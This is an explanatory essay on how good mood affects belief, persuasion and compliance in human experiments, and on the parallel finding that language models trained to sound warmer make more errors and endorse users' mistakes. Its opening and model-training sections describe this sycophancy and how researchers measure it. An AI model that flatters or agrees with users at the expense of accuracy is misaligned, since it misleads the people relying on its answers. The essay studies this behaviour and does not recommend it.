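# Positive mood, gullibility and agreement in people and language models

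## What mood, gullibility and agreement mean in people and in language models

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have run experiments in which they cheer up some participants, sadden others, and then ask everyone to judge a claim, an argument or another person's honesty. In many of these experiments, the cheerful participants believed more of what they heard, and the mildly sad ones judged more carefully. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported something that looks similar in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models they had trained to sound warmer made more mistakes and more often endorsed users' mistakes. Both lines of research bear on whether feeling good or sounding friendly reduces accuracy.

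### Moods and how experimenters produce them

A mood is a mild, lasting feeling with no particular object, whereas an emotion is about something, as fear might be about a tiger. Most psychologists accept that the two differ but disagree about where to draw the line. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, notes that the American psychiatric manual of 1980 compared emotions to weather and moods to climate, and that the American Psychological Association now defines mood both as "a short-lived emotional state" and as a disposition that may last for weeks. The moods in the experiments, such as those induced by a film clip, are short-lived.

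Two dimensions describe most feeling states: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Relaxation and excitement are both pleasant, but excitement is much higher in arousal. Distress is unpleasant, like gloom, and high in arousal, like excitement. Gasper and Spencer (2018) point out in *Affective Ingredients* that most research on feeling and thinking compares mildly happy people with mildly sad ones, so findings about a "bad mood" are usually about sadness and may not hold for anger or worry. According to feelings-as-information theory, the best-known explanation of the findings, people treat their feelings as evidence of whether a situation is safe or calls for care.

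To show that mood changes judgement, experimenters have to produce the mood themselves and assign people to it at random. Forgas's *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust* reviews studies that use three common methods to produce a mood. Participants watch a happy or sad film, recall a good or bad episode from their own lives, or do a task and hear that they did well or badly, regardless of how they actually did. They then do the judgement task, which the experimenters present as unrelated.

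Researchers then check whether the method worked by asking participants to rate their mood. In *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*, Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026) asked 166 people online to mark how happy they felt on a line from 0 to 100, before and after watching a clip of a few minutes (one was the scene in *Dead Poets Society* where the pupils climb on their desks). The participants also rated their sadness, anxiety and calm, partly so that they would be less likely to notice that the study was about happiness. Happiness rose by a modest 0.43 standard deviations, and a sizeable share of the participants reported no rise.

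Mood inductions as a whole have a larger effect than that. Joseph, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *The manipulation of affect*, pooled 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. Using the same data, Mageras and colleagues report an effect of 1.59 for procedures meant to make people feel bad, but only 0.91 for those meant to make them feel good. So a difference between a happy group and a sad group may be due more to the sadness than to the happiness. Researchers can tell which group changed only by including a third group in a neutral mood.

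Arousal is a further complication. *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?* (Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues, 2019) combined 45 film studies and found that both pleasant and unpleasant clips changed arousal at least as much as valence. A difference from the neutral group could therefore come mostly from excitement rather than from feeling good or bad. The paper also notes that, with almost every method, participants may guess what the experimenter wants and supply it. Someone asked to rate his happiness after watching a comedy can easily guess the expected answer. The judgement task is harder to fake, since few participants know that happy people are supposed to be more gullible.

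### Gullibility, compliance and sycophancy

Gullibility means accepting a claim that the available evidence gives good reason to doubt. Teunisse and Case, in *Gullibility and Replying to Scam Emails*, define it slightly more narrowly, as accepting a false premise despite cues that the source is untrustworthy. Both definitions depend on what the person could have noticed, so believing a misspelt email from a foreign prince is gullible, but being fooled by a flawless forgery is not. Teunisse, Case and two colleagues built a 12-item questionnaire to measure gullibility. In *I should have known better* (2020), they checked it against two groups that ought to differ, scam victims and members of a sceptics' society. The questionnaire measures gullibility as a lasting trait, whereas the mood experiments treat it as something that can change within an hour.

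An essay in *The Social Psychology of Gullibility* points out that people often call others gullible for departing from what everyone around them thinks, which is a different standard from the scientific one. Forgas, for example, lists Marxism and postmodernism alongside belief in witches as false doctrines that many people trust, a grouping many of his readers would dispute. Experiments avoid such disputes when they use statements the experimenter knows to be true or false, such as a suspect's denial of a theft, but they don't always do this. The review *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?* uses "gullibility" to cover detecting lies, accepting misleading information, and seeing meaning in random patterns. Random patterns have no hidden message, so the last of these can show only how ready people are to see one.

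Compliance means doing what another person asks. It can occur without any belief, as when someone gives money to a street collector to get away, while convinced that the charity is a bad one. The distinction between compliance and belief matters for language models because much of what looks like belief in them could be closer to compliance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse. To distinguish sycophancy from ignorance, researchers ask the model a question neutrally, then ask it again with the user's mistaken opinion attached. If the model answers correctly the first time and wrongly the second, it had the information and the user's opinion changed the output.

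Warmth is the degree to which someone's words signal friendliness and good intent. Warmth and agreement can each occur without the other. A doctor can kindly tell a patient that a lump needs a biopsy, and a salesman can agree with everything a customer says while sounding indifferent.

### Being a better judge and being a more suspicious one

If sad participants catch more lies than happy ones, they may be better at distinguishing lies from truths, or they may simply be calling more things lies. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among the theory's uses and give the formulas.

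The theory pictures the listener as follows. Every statement leaves some impression of dishonesty, stronger or weaker. Lies on average leave a stronger impression than truths, but both vary, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The listener sets a threshold and says "lie" whenever the impression exceeds it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias is the general lean towards believing or doubting, and it depends on where the listener puts the threshold. To compute either one, take H, the share of lies that the listener calls lies, and F, the share of truths that the listener calls lies:

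d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 75% becomes 0.67. A d′ of 0 means the listener cannot tell lies from truths. The second measure, c, is 0 for a listener who leans neither way and negative for one who leans towards saying "lie".

| Listener | Says "lie" to lies | Says "lie" to truths | d′ | c |
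|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Wary | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Discerning | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

The wary listener catches 15 more lies in every hundred than the even-handed one, but also accuses 17 more honest speakers in every hundred. The two have the same d′, and either would pick out the lie about 64% of the time if given one lie and one truth side by side. The discerning listener catches exactly as many lies as the wary one but accuses fewer honest speakers, and so has a much higher d′.

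Results for lies alone cannot distinguish the wary listener from the discerning one. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on the proportion of lies. When half the statements are lies, the even-handed listener gets 60% right and the wary listener 59%. When only one in ten is a lie, the even-handed listener still gets 60% right, but the wary one falls to about 46%. Most ordinary conversation is presumably closer to the second case.

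This problem has already arisen in research on fake news. In *Bad News*, an online game, players learn the techniques of misinformation by spreading it, and early evaluations found that they trusted false headlines less afterwards. A later re-analysis separated discrimination from bias. In all but two of the data sets, it found that players doubted headlines in general more after the game but were no better at telling true from false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, followed up one of the exceptions, a study in India where everybody saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set might just have been easier. The follow-up tested 150 Indian participants, reversed the order of the sets for about half of them, and found no change in discrimination or bias. A few other recent experiments found gains in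 discrimination, mostly very small.

Many studies of news use a simpler measure, the rating for true items minus the rating for false ones. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* calls this difference discernment and pairs it with a separate measure of scepticism. Discernment is easier to understand than d′, but it does not fully remove bias. A very suspicious listener who says "lie" to 95% of lies and 85% of truths has a gap of only 10 percentage points, against 20 for the even-handed listener, yet has the higher d′ (0.61). But d′ assumes that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that researchers cannot check this assumption using only yes-or-no answers.

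The same reasoning applies to sycophancy. A model that contradicts everybody scores well on a test in which every user is wrong. Researchers need to include some users who are right to find out whether a model has become worse at judging claims or merely more agreeable.

### The listener's mood and the speaker's warmth

Two questions about good mood and truth are easily confused: whether a happy listener checks less carefully what somebody else says, and whether a friendly speaker says fewer things that are true but unwelcome. Answering one doesn't answer the other, because a cheerful customer may believe a false claim from an unfriendly mechanic, and someone in a bad mood can still praise a bad haircut.

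In nearly all the work on gullibility that Forgas reviews, the experimenter changes the mood of the person who judges, not the speaker. He also reports a few results about speakers, for instance that people in a good mood disclosed more intimate things about themselves. Gasper and Spencer cite experiments in which happy people wrote less persuasive arguments than sad ones. Neither finding is about honesty, and a weak argument can still be sincere.

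Most model experiments are closer to the question about the speaker. Researchers change how the model sounds and then count the errors in its output. The fit is imperfect because a chatbot also responds to what it is told. When a user writes that vaccines cause autism, for example, the model's output either goes along with the claim or corrects it. Still, the researchers change the friendliness of the model's words and do not induce a mood, as they might in a person by showing a comedy. The mood experiments on people are therefore weaker evidence about friendly chatbots than they first appear, and studies of flattery and white lies are probably the closer comparison.

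The two effects could also add up. If a friendly assistant is less accurate and its friendliness puts the user in a good mood, the user may check its answers less even though they are more likely to be wrong. This is a conjecture, and testing it would take an experiment that measured both the assistant's accuracy and the user's mood and checking.

### How developers make an assistant

If a language model shows anything like the human trade-off between kindness and candour, any explanation lies in how developers make the model.

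A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. During training, it predicts each next fragment in an enormous collection of human writing. After each prediction, a procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Grammar and facts help with this task, as do patterns in how people treat each other. For example, condolence letters are gentle, and hosts rarely tell their guests that they are wrong. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper.

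Post-training, which covers all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually starts with fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on conversations where an assistant responds well. Next, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model that scores answers. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so raters should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. The developers then adjust the assistant towards answers with high scores. Many now also use ratings by other models, and tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. After training, a company can still change the assistant's manner with a system prompt,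 a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

Human habits could enter a model at either stage of training. If warm people in the training text tend to soften bad news, training a model to use warm language may also make it soften bad news, because it learned the two together. If raters like answers that agree with them, their scores will favour agreement, and they cannot mark down errors they do not notice. Neither outcome is certain, because careful raters can reward polite corrections and developers can write examples full of them. How much harm warmth does in practice therefore has to be measured in each model.

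The word "mood" means something different for models than for people. Applied to a model, it can refer to the tone of the output or to an internal representation, such as an emotion vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. It does not refer to felt experience. Rust writes of an expert consensus that language models lack subjective awareness, though she cites only a 2024 magazine article for it, and philosophers still disagree. The experiments do not depend on settling that question, but they cannot rely on self-report as studies of people do. A participant who marks 80 on a line from 0 to 100 gives fair evidence of how she feels, whereas a chatbot that writes "I'm in a great mood today" gives evidence about the tone of its output.

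## How mood changes the effect of weak arguments

If a good mood makes people gullible, weak arguments should persuade cheerful people more easily than sad people. Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1990) tested this in *Mood and persuasion*, in two experiments with 162 women students. Much of the later work on mood and persuasion builds on their result.

### Strong and weak arguments for a higher fee

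In the first experiment, 87 students at a German university spent 15 minutes describing a pleasant or unpleasant event from their lives, supposedly to help the researchers build a questionnaire about life events. Then, in what they thought was a separate study, they heard a tape that gave either strong or weak arguments for raising the student services fee. Afterwards they rated their approval of the increase from 1 to 9, listed their thoughts about the message, and judged how good the arguments were. A control group gave its opinion of a higher fee without describing an event or hearing a tape.

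The researchers also varied what the students believed the study was for. They told some that it was about understanding language, which gave them no particular reason to assess the arguments. They told others that it was about evaluating arguments, and asked them to pay attention to the arguments they heard. A review by Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990), also titled *Mood and persuasion*, and Hughes's *Negative Affect as a Danger Signal* (2006) give the average approval in each group.

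| Attention on | Mood | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Good | 4.6 | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| Language | Bad | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Arguments | Good | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Arguments | Bad | 7.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The control group averaged 3.3. Among the students who thought the study was about language, those in the worse mood approved of the fee more after hearing strong arguments, but weak arguments had no effect on them. For those in the better mood, approval rose by about 1.4 points whether the arguments were strong or weak, so strong arguments persuaded them less than they persuaded the students in the worse mood.

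Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (here the quality of the arguments) depends on another (here mood). Its size is the difference between the two gaps:

(5.4 − 3.0) − (4.6 − 4.7) = 2.5

The gap in approval between the two tapes was larger in the bad mood than in the good one. If a good mood simply made people agreeable, it would raise approval by about the same amount after both tapes, and the gap would be the same in both moods. Averaged over the two tapes, approval was 4.65 in the good mood and 4.2 in the bad one, and Hughes notes that Bless and colleagues found no overall effect of mood. The gap is much like discrimination in lie detection, and the average is much like response bias, so in those terms the sad students discriminated better without being more suspicious.

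An experiment with only one tape cannot detect this interaction. The happy students would have looked easier to persuade if the study had used only the weak tape, and harder to persuade if it had used only the strong one. Schwarz and colleagues point out that many older studies have this flaw. In 1965, for instance, Janis, Kaye and Kirshner found that people who ate while reading a persuasive text changed their minds more than people who did not. Because all the arguments were of one quality, the results can't show whether the food made readers less critical or made them like the message. The interaction also means that a speaker with a strong case may do better not to open with jokes.

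The thoughts the students listed fit the same pattern. Among students in a bad mood, 31% of thoughts were favourable after the strong tape and 6% after the weak one. Among students in a good mood, the figures were 14% and 16%. But when the researchers asked directly how good the arguments were, happy and sad students gave the same ratings, about 6.0 out of 9 for the strong arguments and 3.5 for the weak ones. So the happy students could tell a bad argument from a good one, but didn't use the difference when deciding what they thought of the fee. The equal ratings also count against the common idea that people in a bad mood apply a harsher standard to everything.

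On average, students in the "bad mood" groups still rated their mood above 5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 9 ("very good"). In the first experiment, those who had recalled an unpleasant event averaged 6.1, and those who had recalled a pleasant one averaged 7.0. In the second, the averages were 5.5 and 6.4. The researchers therefore compared students who felt fairly good with students who felt a little better. Nobody heard the tape without first having their mood altered, so it is unclear which of the two moods made the difference. Mackie and Worth (1989) and Innes and Ahrens did compare happy people with people whose mood they had left alone, and the people in the second group distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. This suggests that good mood explains at least part of the difference.

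The groups were also small, with 87 students split into nine groups of about ten, so the nearly identical 4.6 and 4.7 could easily hide a real difference. A second measure, the fee that students recommended, gave less clear results. Happy students proposed about 51 marks after the strong tape and 56 after the weak one, as though the weak arguments had worked better. Being persuaded by weak arguments for a fee rise is also gullibility only in a loose sense, because a fee rise is neither true nor false, and it may be sensible even when the arguments for it are weak.

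### Why a happy listener might not weigh the arguments

Persuasion researchers distinguish systematic processing, in which people judge a message by examining its arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on simple cues such as who is speaking. The students in the worse mood seem to have processed the tape systematically, and the others seem not to have. There are several explanations for this difference.

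One explanation is feelings-as-information theory, which Schwarz set out in *Feelings as Information* (1989). People take a bad mood as evidence that something is wrong, so they look closely at details. A good mood makes that effort seem unnecessary. They approach whatever they do next in the same way, even if it has nothing to do with what caused the mood.

The theory also has a more direct form, in which people ask themselves "How do I feel about it?" and mistake their mood for a reaction to the thing they are judging. This alone predicts that happy people will approve more of everything, which did not happen with the fee. But it may still explain the happy students' moderate approval. They had skipped the arguments, and Schwarz and colleagues suggest they could have based their opinion on their mood instead.

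Mackie and Worth favoured a rival explanation based on limited capacity. Pleasant memories are numerous and closely linked, so a good mood may fill the mind with pleasant thoughts and leave less capacity for thinking about the message. But a bad mood may also take up capacity, since unpleasant events set people searching for explanations. We can't tell from the idea of limited capacity alone which mood takes up more.

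Mood maintenance is a third possibility. Alice Isen and her colleagues proposed that happy people avoid mental effort because it might spoil how they feel.

These explanations differ over what would make a happy person careful. If happy people lack motivation, a good reason to pay attention should be enough, whereas if they lack capacity, they need more time or fewer distractions. The gap between strong and weak arguments was −0.1 among happy students without instructions to evaluate the arguments and 2.4 among those with them. The tape ran at a fixed speed, so the instructions could not have given students more time to listen. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that the happy students already had the capacity but had not used it.

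The results are a little less clear than that conclusion suggests. The instruction raised the sad students' gap too, from 2.4 to 4.3, so the difference between the moods shrank only from 2.5 to 1.9. Happy students were no longer indifferent to quality, but groups of ten are too small to show much about the rest. Even with the instruction, 19% of the thoughts happy students listed were favourable, whether they had heard the strong tape or the weak one. This is puzzling, because if people's thoughts about a message determine their opinion of it, the two shares should have differed, as the opinions did. The instruction clearly changed what happy students concluded, but the evidence that it changed how they reasoned is weaker. They may also have taken longer over their answers after the tape ended, and the researchers had no data on that.

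In the second experiment, 75 students heard the same kind of tape, and half of them had to solve simple sums on slides while they listened. Without the sums, the earlier pattern appeared again. With the sums, the sad students no longer favoured the fee more after strong arguments than after weak ones, while the happy students responded as before. This is good evidence that the sad students had been thinking about the arguments, because distracting them changed their opinions. But it doesn't show whether the happy students lacked the motivation or the capacity to do the same, since the sums would make little difference in either case.

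Mackie and Worth tested capacity by varying reading time. In two experiments, which used different topics and different ways of producing the mood, some people had just enough time to read a persuasive text once, and others could read it for as long as they liked. When happy people could set their own pace, they spent longer on the text and distinguished strong from weak arguments about as well as people in an ordinary mood. Mackie and Worth inferred that happy people are willing to think but need more time to do it. Schwarz and colleagues reply that an experimenter who offers unlimited time may be hinting that she wants a considered answer, so the offer would work like an instruction to pay attention.

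The effects of instructions can also be hard to predict. Innes and Ahrens asked some happy readers to imagine that they would have to lead a round-table discussion of the issue, and these readers weighed the arguments. Other happy readers, who had to imagine presenting an appraisal of the text for a class discussion, did not. Nobody has a good explanation for why such similar instructions had different effects.

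Stronger evidence for feelings as information comes from an experiment by Sinclair, Mark and Clore (1994), which Hughes describes. They relied on the weather to produce the mood and found the same pattern as Bless and colleagues. But when they first pointed out that weather can affect mood, the pattern vanished, and strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones regardless of mood. Feelings as information can explain this, because knowing that sunshine has cheered you up makes your mood poor evidence about whether the situation is safe. The result is hard to explain with the capacity account, because that knowledge does not clear your mind of pleasant thoughts. It also does not make the mood less worth keeping. Weather is an imperfect tool, because researchers cannot assign it to individuals as they would a film clip, and some other well-known mood effects have failed to replicate.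 Still, of these tests, this one is the hardest to explain with the rival accounts.

Later work has given other reasons to doubt the capacity account. Gasper and Spencer cite experiments in which positive feeling did not reduce capacity and might have increased it. They also argue that both good and bad moods can promote or inhibit thought, depending on the context, which would not happen if capacity were the whole explanation.

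Feelings-as-information theory also has a weakness. If happy people skip the arguments and take shortcuts, they should rely more than others on cues such as a speaker's expertise. Mackie and Worth looked for this and found only a small effect of borderline statistical significance. In a study of donations, a long list of earlier donors swayed the people in the worse mood but not the cheerful ones. *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics*, a much later paper on who delivers a message, concludes that persuasion research lacks evidence that happy people take such shortcuts. The evidence that happy people sometimes neglect arguments is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they trust experts or follow the crowd instead.

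### When the good mood comes after the arguments

In all these experiments people were in the same mood when they heard the message and when they gave their opinion of it. Bless, Mackie and Schwarz (1992), in *Mood effects on attitude judgments*, separated the two. They used the same arguments about fees, again disguised the study as one about language, and waited 15 minutes before asking for opinions. Some students recalled a good or bad event before the message, so that the mood had worn off by the time they judged the fee. Others heard the message in an ordinary mood and recalled the event just before judging it. The approval ratings, as Schwarz and colleagues report them, were these:

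| Mood produced | Mood | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | Good | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Before the message | Bad | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Just before judging | Good | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Just before judging | Bad | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

When the mood came before the message, the sad students responded more to the quality of the arguments than the happy ones did, as in earlier findings. The happy students responded more when the mood came after the message.

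The researchers propose that happy people simplify the task at whatever stage they have reached. While listening, they ignore the details. When judging, they recall an overall impression, such as that the arguments were pretty good, and rely on that. Overall impressions tend to produce more extreme opinions than recalling the specific arguments, because even a strong case has weaker points. Sad people, on this account, recall the specific arguments and form more moderate opinions.

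A second experiment tested the explanation by controlling what people had in memory. After the message, half the participants rated the overall quality of the arguments, and the other half estimated how many different arguments there had been. The researchers then showed them a comedy sketch, a film about corking wine or a report on a summer camp for children with cancer. This time the sad material did put people in a bad mood. On a scale from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy), the comedy group averaged 7.2, the wine group 6.0 and the summer camp group 4.1.

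Among participants who had formed an overall verdict, the gap in agreement between strong and weak arguments was 2.7 points in a good mood, 2.2 in a neutral mood and 1.0 in a bad mood. The sad participants, unlike the others, made little use of the verdict they remembered. Among participants who had counted arguments, the gap was −0.2 in a good mood, 1.1 in a neutral mood and 1.0 in a bad mood, so only the happy participants ignored the quality of what they had heard.

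So the simple claim that good moods make people uncritical is wrong as it stands. Suppose someone hears a sales talk in an ordinary mood, notices that its arguments are weak, and then has a pleasant lunch. Based on these results, she will reject the offer more firmly than if the lunch had been unpleasant, so the good mood hasn't made her easier to fool. This doesn't make her a better judge in every sense, since a wider gap between her responses to strong and weak arguments may only mean that her opinions are more extreme.

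### Pleasant and unpleasant messages

*Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny* (Wegener, Petty and Smith, 1995) presents the main challenge to the findings so far. Students do not want to pay higher fees, so a speech in favour of them is unwelcome. Perhaps the happy students simply disliked thinking about this topic, rather than being too contented to think in general.

The hedonic contingency view refines the idea of mood maintenance. It holds that almost any activity would make sad people feel somewhat better, so they have little reason to be choosy. Most activities would make happy people feel slightly worse, so they learn to attend to how an activity is likely to make them feel. The view therefore predicts that happy people will think hard about a message likely to keep them happy and avoid thinking about one likely to bring them down.

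In their first experiment, happy people scrutinised a message more than people in a neutral mood did, as long as it didn't threaten their mood. Feelings-as-information theory and the capacity account both predict the opposite. In the second experiment, happy and sad people read either an uplifting message, which argued for something they already favoured, or a depressing one, which argued for something they opposed. *Mood and Information Processing* (Handley and Lassiter, 2002) describes the results: argument quality made more difference to happy people when the message was uplifting than when it was depressing, while sad people responded to argument quality in both cases. Happy people read the uplifting message more carefully than sad people did.

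If that is right, a cheerful person would examine an offer of a free holiday more closely than a sad person would, and a warning about a gas leak less closely. Much of the danger of a good mood would then come from ignoring well-founded bad news, and comparatively little from falling for attractive promises. The second experiment has a flaw, though, because the uplifting message was also the welcome one and the depressing message the unwelcome one. The result may therefore depend more on whether people agreed with a message than on how pleasant it was.

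Handley and Lassiter reused the materials from that experiment. Happy people again processed the arguments more thoroughly when the message was uplifting, but so did sad people, at least when nobody had told them in advance how the message would make them feel. In another experiment, participants watched a video and marked each point where they saw a meaningful action. Happy and sad people marked more actions in a pleasant video than in a neutral one, while people in a neutral mood marked about as many in both. The proposed explanation for the sad viewers is that they look for whatever might cheer them up.

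This is a problem for all the accounts. Wegener and colleagues expected sad people to examine all messages alike, and the sad students in Bless and colleagues' study did examine an unwelcome argument for higher fees. Handley and Lassiter also list conditions under which happy people process unpleasant information carefully, such as when it is urgent, when it concerns them personally, or when they are asked to examine it. The strict version of mood maintenance, in which staying happy always takes priority, therefore fails.

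In two other accounts, neither mood by itself makes people careful or careless. The psychologist René Ziegler has developed one, in which people in either mood scrutinise a message more when its source does not fit how they feel. A happy listener might therefore pay closer attention to someone untrustworthy. The other, by Clore and colleagues, appears in the textbook chapter *Do Positive Emotions Always Broaden Our Attention?*. In this account, a positive feeling works as a "go" signal for whatever style of thinking a person is already using, while a negative feeling prompts a change of style. That would explain why happy students became careful once they were told to evaluate the arguments. It fits the sad students less well, since they should then have abandoned careful thinking but showed the widest gap of all, at 4.3 points.

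### How much people are already thinking

Some of these conflicts may come from treating mood as if it had one effect. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, argue that its effect depends on how much people are already thinking. When they are hardly thinking, a pleasant feeling makes them view whatever is in front of them more favourably. When they are thinking hard, it biases their thoughts, or they treat the feeling as evidence. Mood determines how much they think only when nothing else has already done so.

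In a 1993 experiment, people saw an advertisement for a pen during either a humorous or a neutral television programme. The researchers had told some of them they would choose a pen as a gift at the end, which gave them a reason to think about the advertisement. The rest expected to choose a brand of coffee. The humorous programme improved opinions of the pen in both groups. It did this by producing more favourable thoughts about the pen in the group expecting one, but it improved the other group's opinions without producing such thoughts.

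So although Bless and colleagues did not find a general rise in persuasion, one does occur in other settings. Even sadness can raise approval. In a 1997 experiment, participants rated a sad story more highly if they were already sad, presumably because a sad story is supposed to make its reader sad.

Such a scheme can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, unless researchers control the amount of thinking beforehand, as they did in the pen experiment. A later study, *Mood State, Issue Involvement, and Argument Strength on Responses to Persuasive Appeals*, tried to control it by varying how much the issue mattered to its 144 psychology students. Strong and weak arguments persuaded the happy students equally, while only strong ones persuaded the sad students, as in 1990. But the students' personal stake had no effect on their attitudes. If a stake makes people think hard, it should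 have made the happy students more careful, as the instruction to evaluate arguments had. Perhaps the stake was too small to matter, or perhaps happy people need more than a personal interest to focus on the arguments.

Hughes ran a larger experiment with 183 participants and got a different result. She compared a neutral mood with a bad one, and had everyone read a case for making a statistics course compulsory. She induced the bad mood openly in some participants and with subliminal cues in others. People in the neutral mood rated the strong version of the case as stronger than the weak version, by an average of 5.19 to 4.15. People in the bad mood rated the two almost equally, at 4.64 and 4.65. The subliminal cues had not made anyone report feeling worse, but the participants she had openly put in a bad mood also failed to tell the two versions apart.

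Hughes's study differs from the 1990 experiment in that it had no happy group, and the comparison concerns how strong people thought the arguments were, which mood had not affected in 1990. Hughes thinks her result depended on what made the arguments weak. An earlier study that found an advantage for people in a bad mood used statistics in its strong messages and anecdotes in its weak ones, a difference that readers can spot at a glance. Both of Hughes's messages contained statistics, and the weak one had faulty logic. It argued, for example, that numeracy is a more important issue than drunken behaviour on campus, which is easy to agree with but gives no reason to make a statistics course compulsory. If she is right, a mildly bad mood helps people notice when evidence is missing, but not when an argument with plenty of evidence doesn't support its conclusion.

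Her explanation also raises a problem with the whole method. Researchers usually decide which arguments are strong by asking a separate group of people which ones they find convincing. The "weak arguments" in one experiment can therefore have obvious gaps while those in another have well-hidden fallacies, and mood may affect responses to the two kinds quite differently.

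## Saying yes, flattering and telling white lies

The students in the fee experiments gave up nothing by stating their opinions. Agreeing to a request usually takes time or money, and people often agree without being convinced of anything. If a good mood makes people easier to sway in general, cheerful people should also say yes to requests more often.

### A telephone booth and a list of donors

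In 1988 the psychologist Gerd Bohner tested this on 52 people who were about to use a public telephone in a German city. Half of them found a one-mark coin in the booth, worth about half a US dollar. Earlier tests had shown that finding a coin improved people's mood. Before they could dial, a woman working with Bohner asked to make her own call first. She told half of them that she had to reach her boss, who would be in his office for only five more minutes. To the others she gave no good reason. Schwarz and colleagues report how many let her go first:

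| | Good reason | No good reason | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a coin | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Found nothing | 92% | 39% | 66% |

Finding a coin did not make people more compliant overall. A good reason raised compliance by 53 percentage points among those who had found nothing and by 25 points among those who had found a coin. The fee experiments showed a similar pattern.

The resemblance is weak evidence because the interaction was not statistically significant. With about 13 people in each group, the difference between two such gaps has a standard error of roughly 24 points, and the observed difference was 28. The reason had a significant effect in only one group, which doesn't show that the two effects differ. The overall figures are also uncertain by about 25 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate rise in compliance.

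Bohner, Crow and colleagues (1992), in *Affect and persuasion*, report another experiment, in which the request was for money. They gave 64 people a bogus aptitude test and told them that they had done well or badly. On a scale from 1 to 9, the first group then rated their mood at 6.5 and the second at 4.8. Each person went to wait alone in a hall, supposedly for the next study, where a woman wearing the name tag of a fictitious charity asked for a donation. The money was for wheelchair ramps in university buildings (a strong case) or a separate library for disabled students (a weak one). She also showed a list of earlier donors with either 2 or 19 names on it. Everyone had at least five marks in change, because the researchers had just paid them. These percentages gave something:

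| Names on the list | Cause | Good mood | Bad mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ramps | 100% | 88% |
| 2 | Library | 100% | 25% |
| 19 | Ramps | 88% | 88% |
| 19 | Library | 75% | 88% |

With the short list, people in a bad mood mostly gave to the ramps and mostly refused the library. With the long list, they gave to both, and their average gift to the library rose from 0.50 to 2.67 marks. Neither the cause nor the list made a significant difference to people in a good mood. Everyone in a good mood who saw the short list donated, so the long list could not have raised the percentage who gave. It could have raised the amounts, but they were slightly lower with the long list.

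Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people in a bad mood look for more information when a message gives them little. The message here was one sentence about a library, so it was reasonable for them to consider how many other people had donated. But considering more evidence helps only if the evidence is genuine, and a list of names is easy to forge. A dishonest collector would have done better with people in a bad mood by showing them a padded list than an honest list of two.

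Cheerful people donated more often than gloomy people in this experiment, 29 out of 32 against 23 out of 32. Almost all of the difference comes from the library with the short list, where all eight cheerful people gave and only two of the eight gloomy ones did. So the result supports only the narrow claim that happy people agree more readily when the case is poor and nobody else seems to have been convinced by it, not that they are more compliant in general. Even for the narrow claim, the evidence is weak because there were only eight people per group.

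### Helping, and being asked rudely

The idea that happy people say yes comes largely from older research on helping. In a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, people who found a dime in the coin return of a public telephone were more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. A free cookie also made people more helpful, and other researchers found similar effects from sunshine and pleasant music. However, Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) failed to replicate the famous dime result.

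Even where happy people help more, they are selective. Isen and Simmonds (1978) asked people to help by reading some material. People already in a good mood were especially willing when told the material would improve their mood, but rarely agreed when told it would make them feel worse. A good mood also doesn't make people more willing to carry out requests to hurt somebody. Both results fit Isen's idea of mood maintenance. On this account, a cheerful person would be a poor target for a con artist who needs the victim to do something dull or upsetting.

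Unpleasant feelings such as guilt and embarrassment can also raise compliance. Wallace and Sadalla (1966) had an accomplice get participants to play with a laboratory instrument, which then flashed and smoked. Those who thought they had broken it were more willing than others to volunteer for a later study involving electric shocks. In an experiment by Cann and Blackwelder (1984), a stranger asked students to deliver notes to a friend elsewhere in the building. Of those approached in a corridor, 45% agreed, compared with 80% of those approached outside a public toilet, where the encounter was presumably more uncomfortable. Compliance may therefore depend as much on arousal, or on wanting an awkward encounter to end, as on feeling good.

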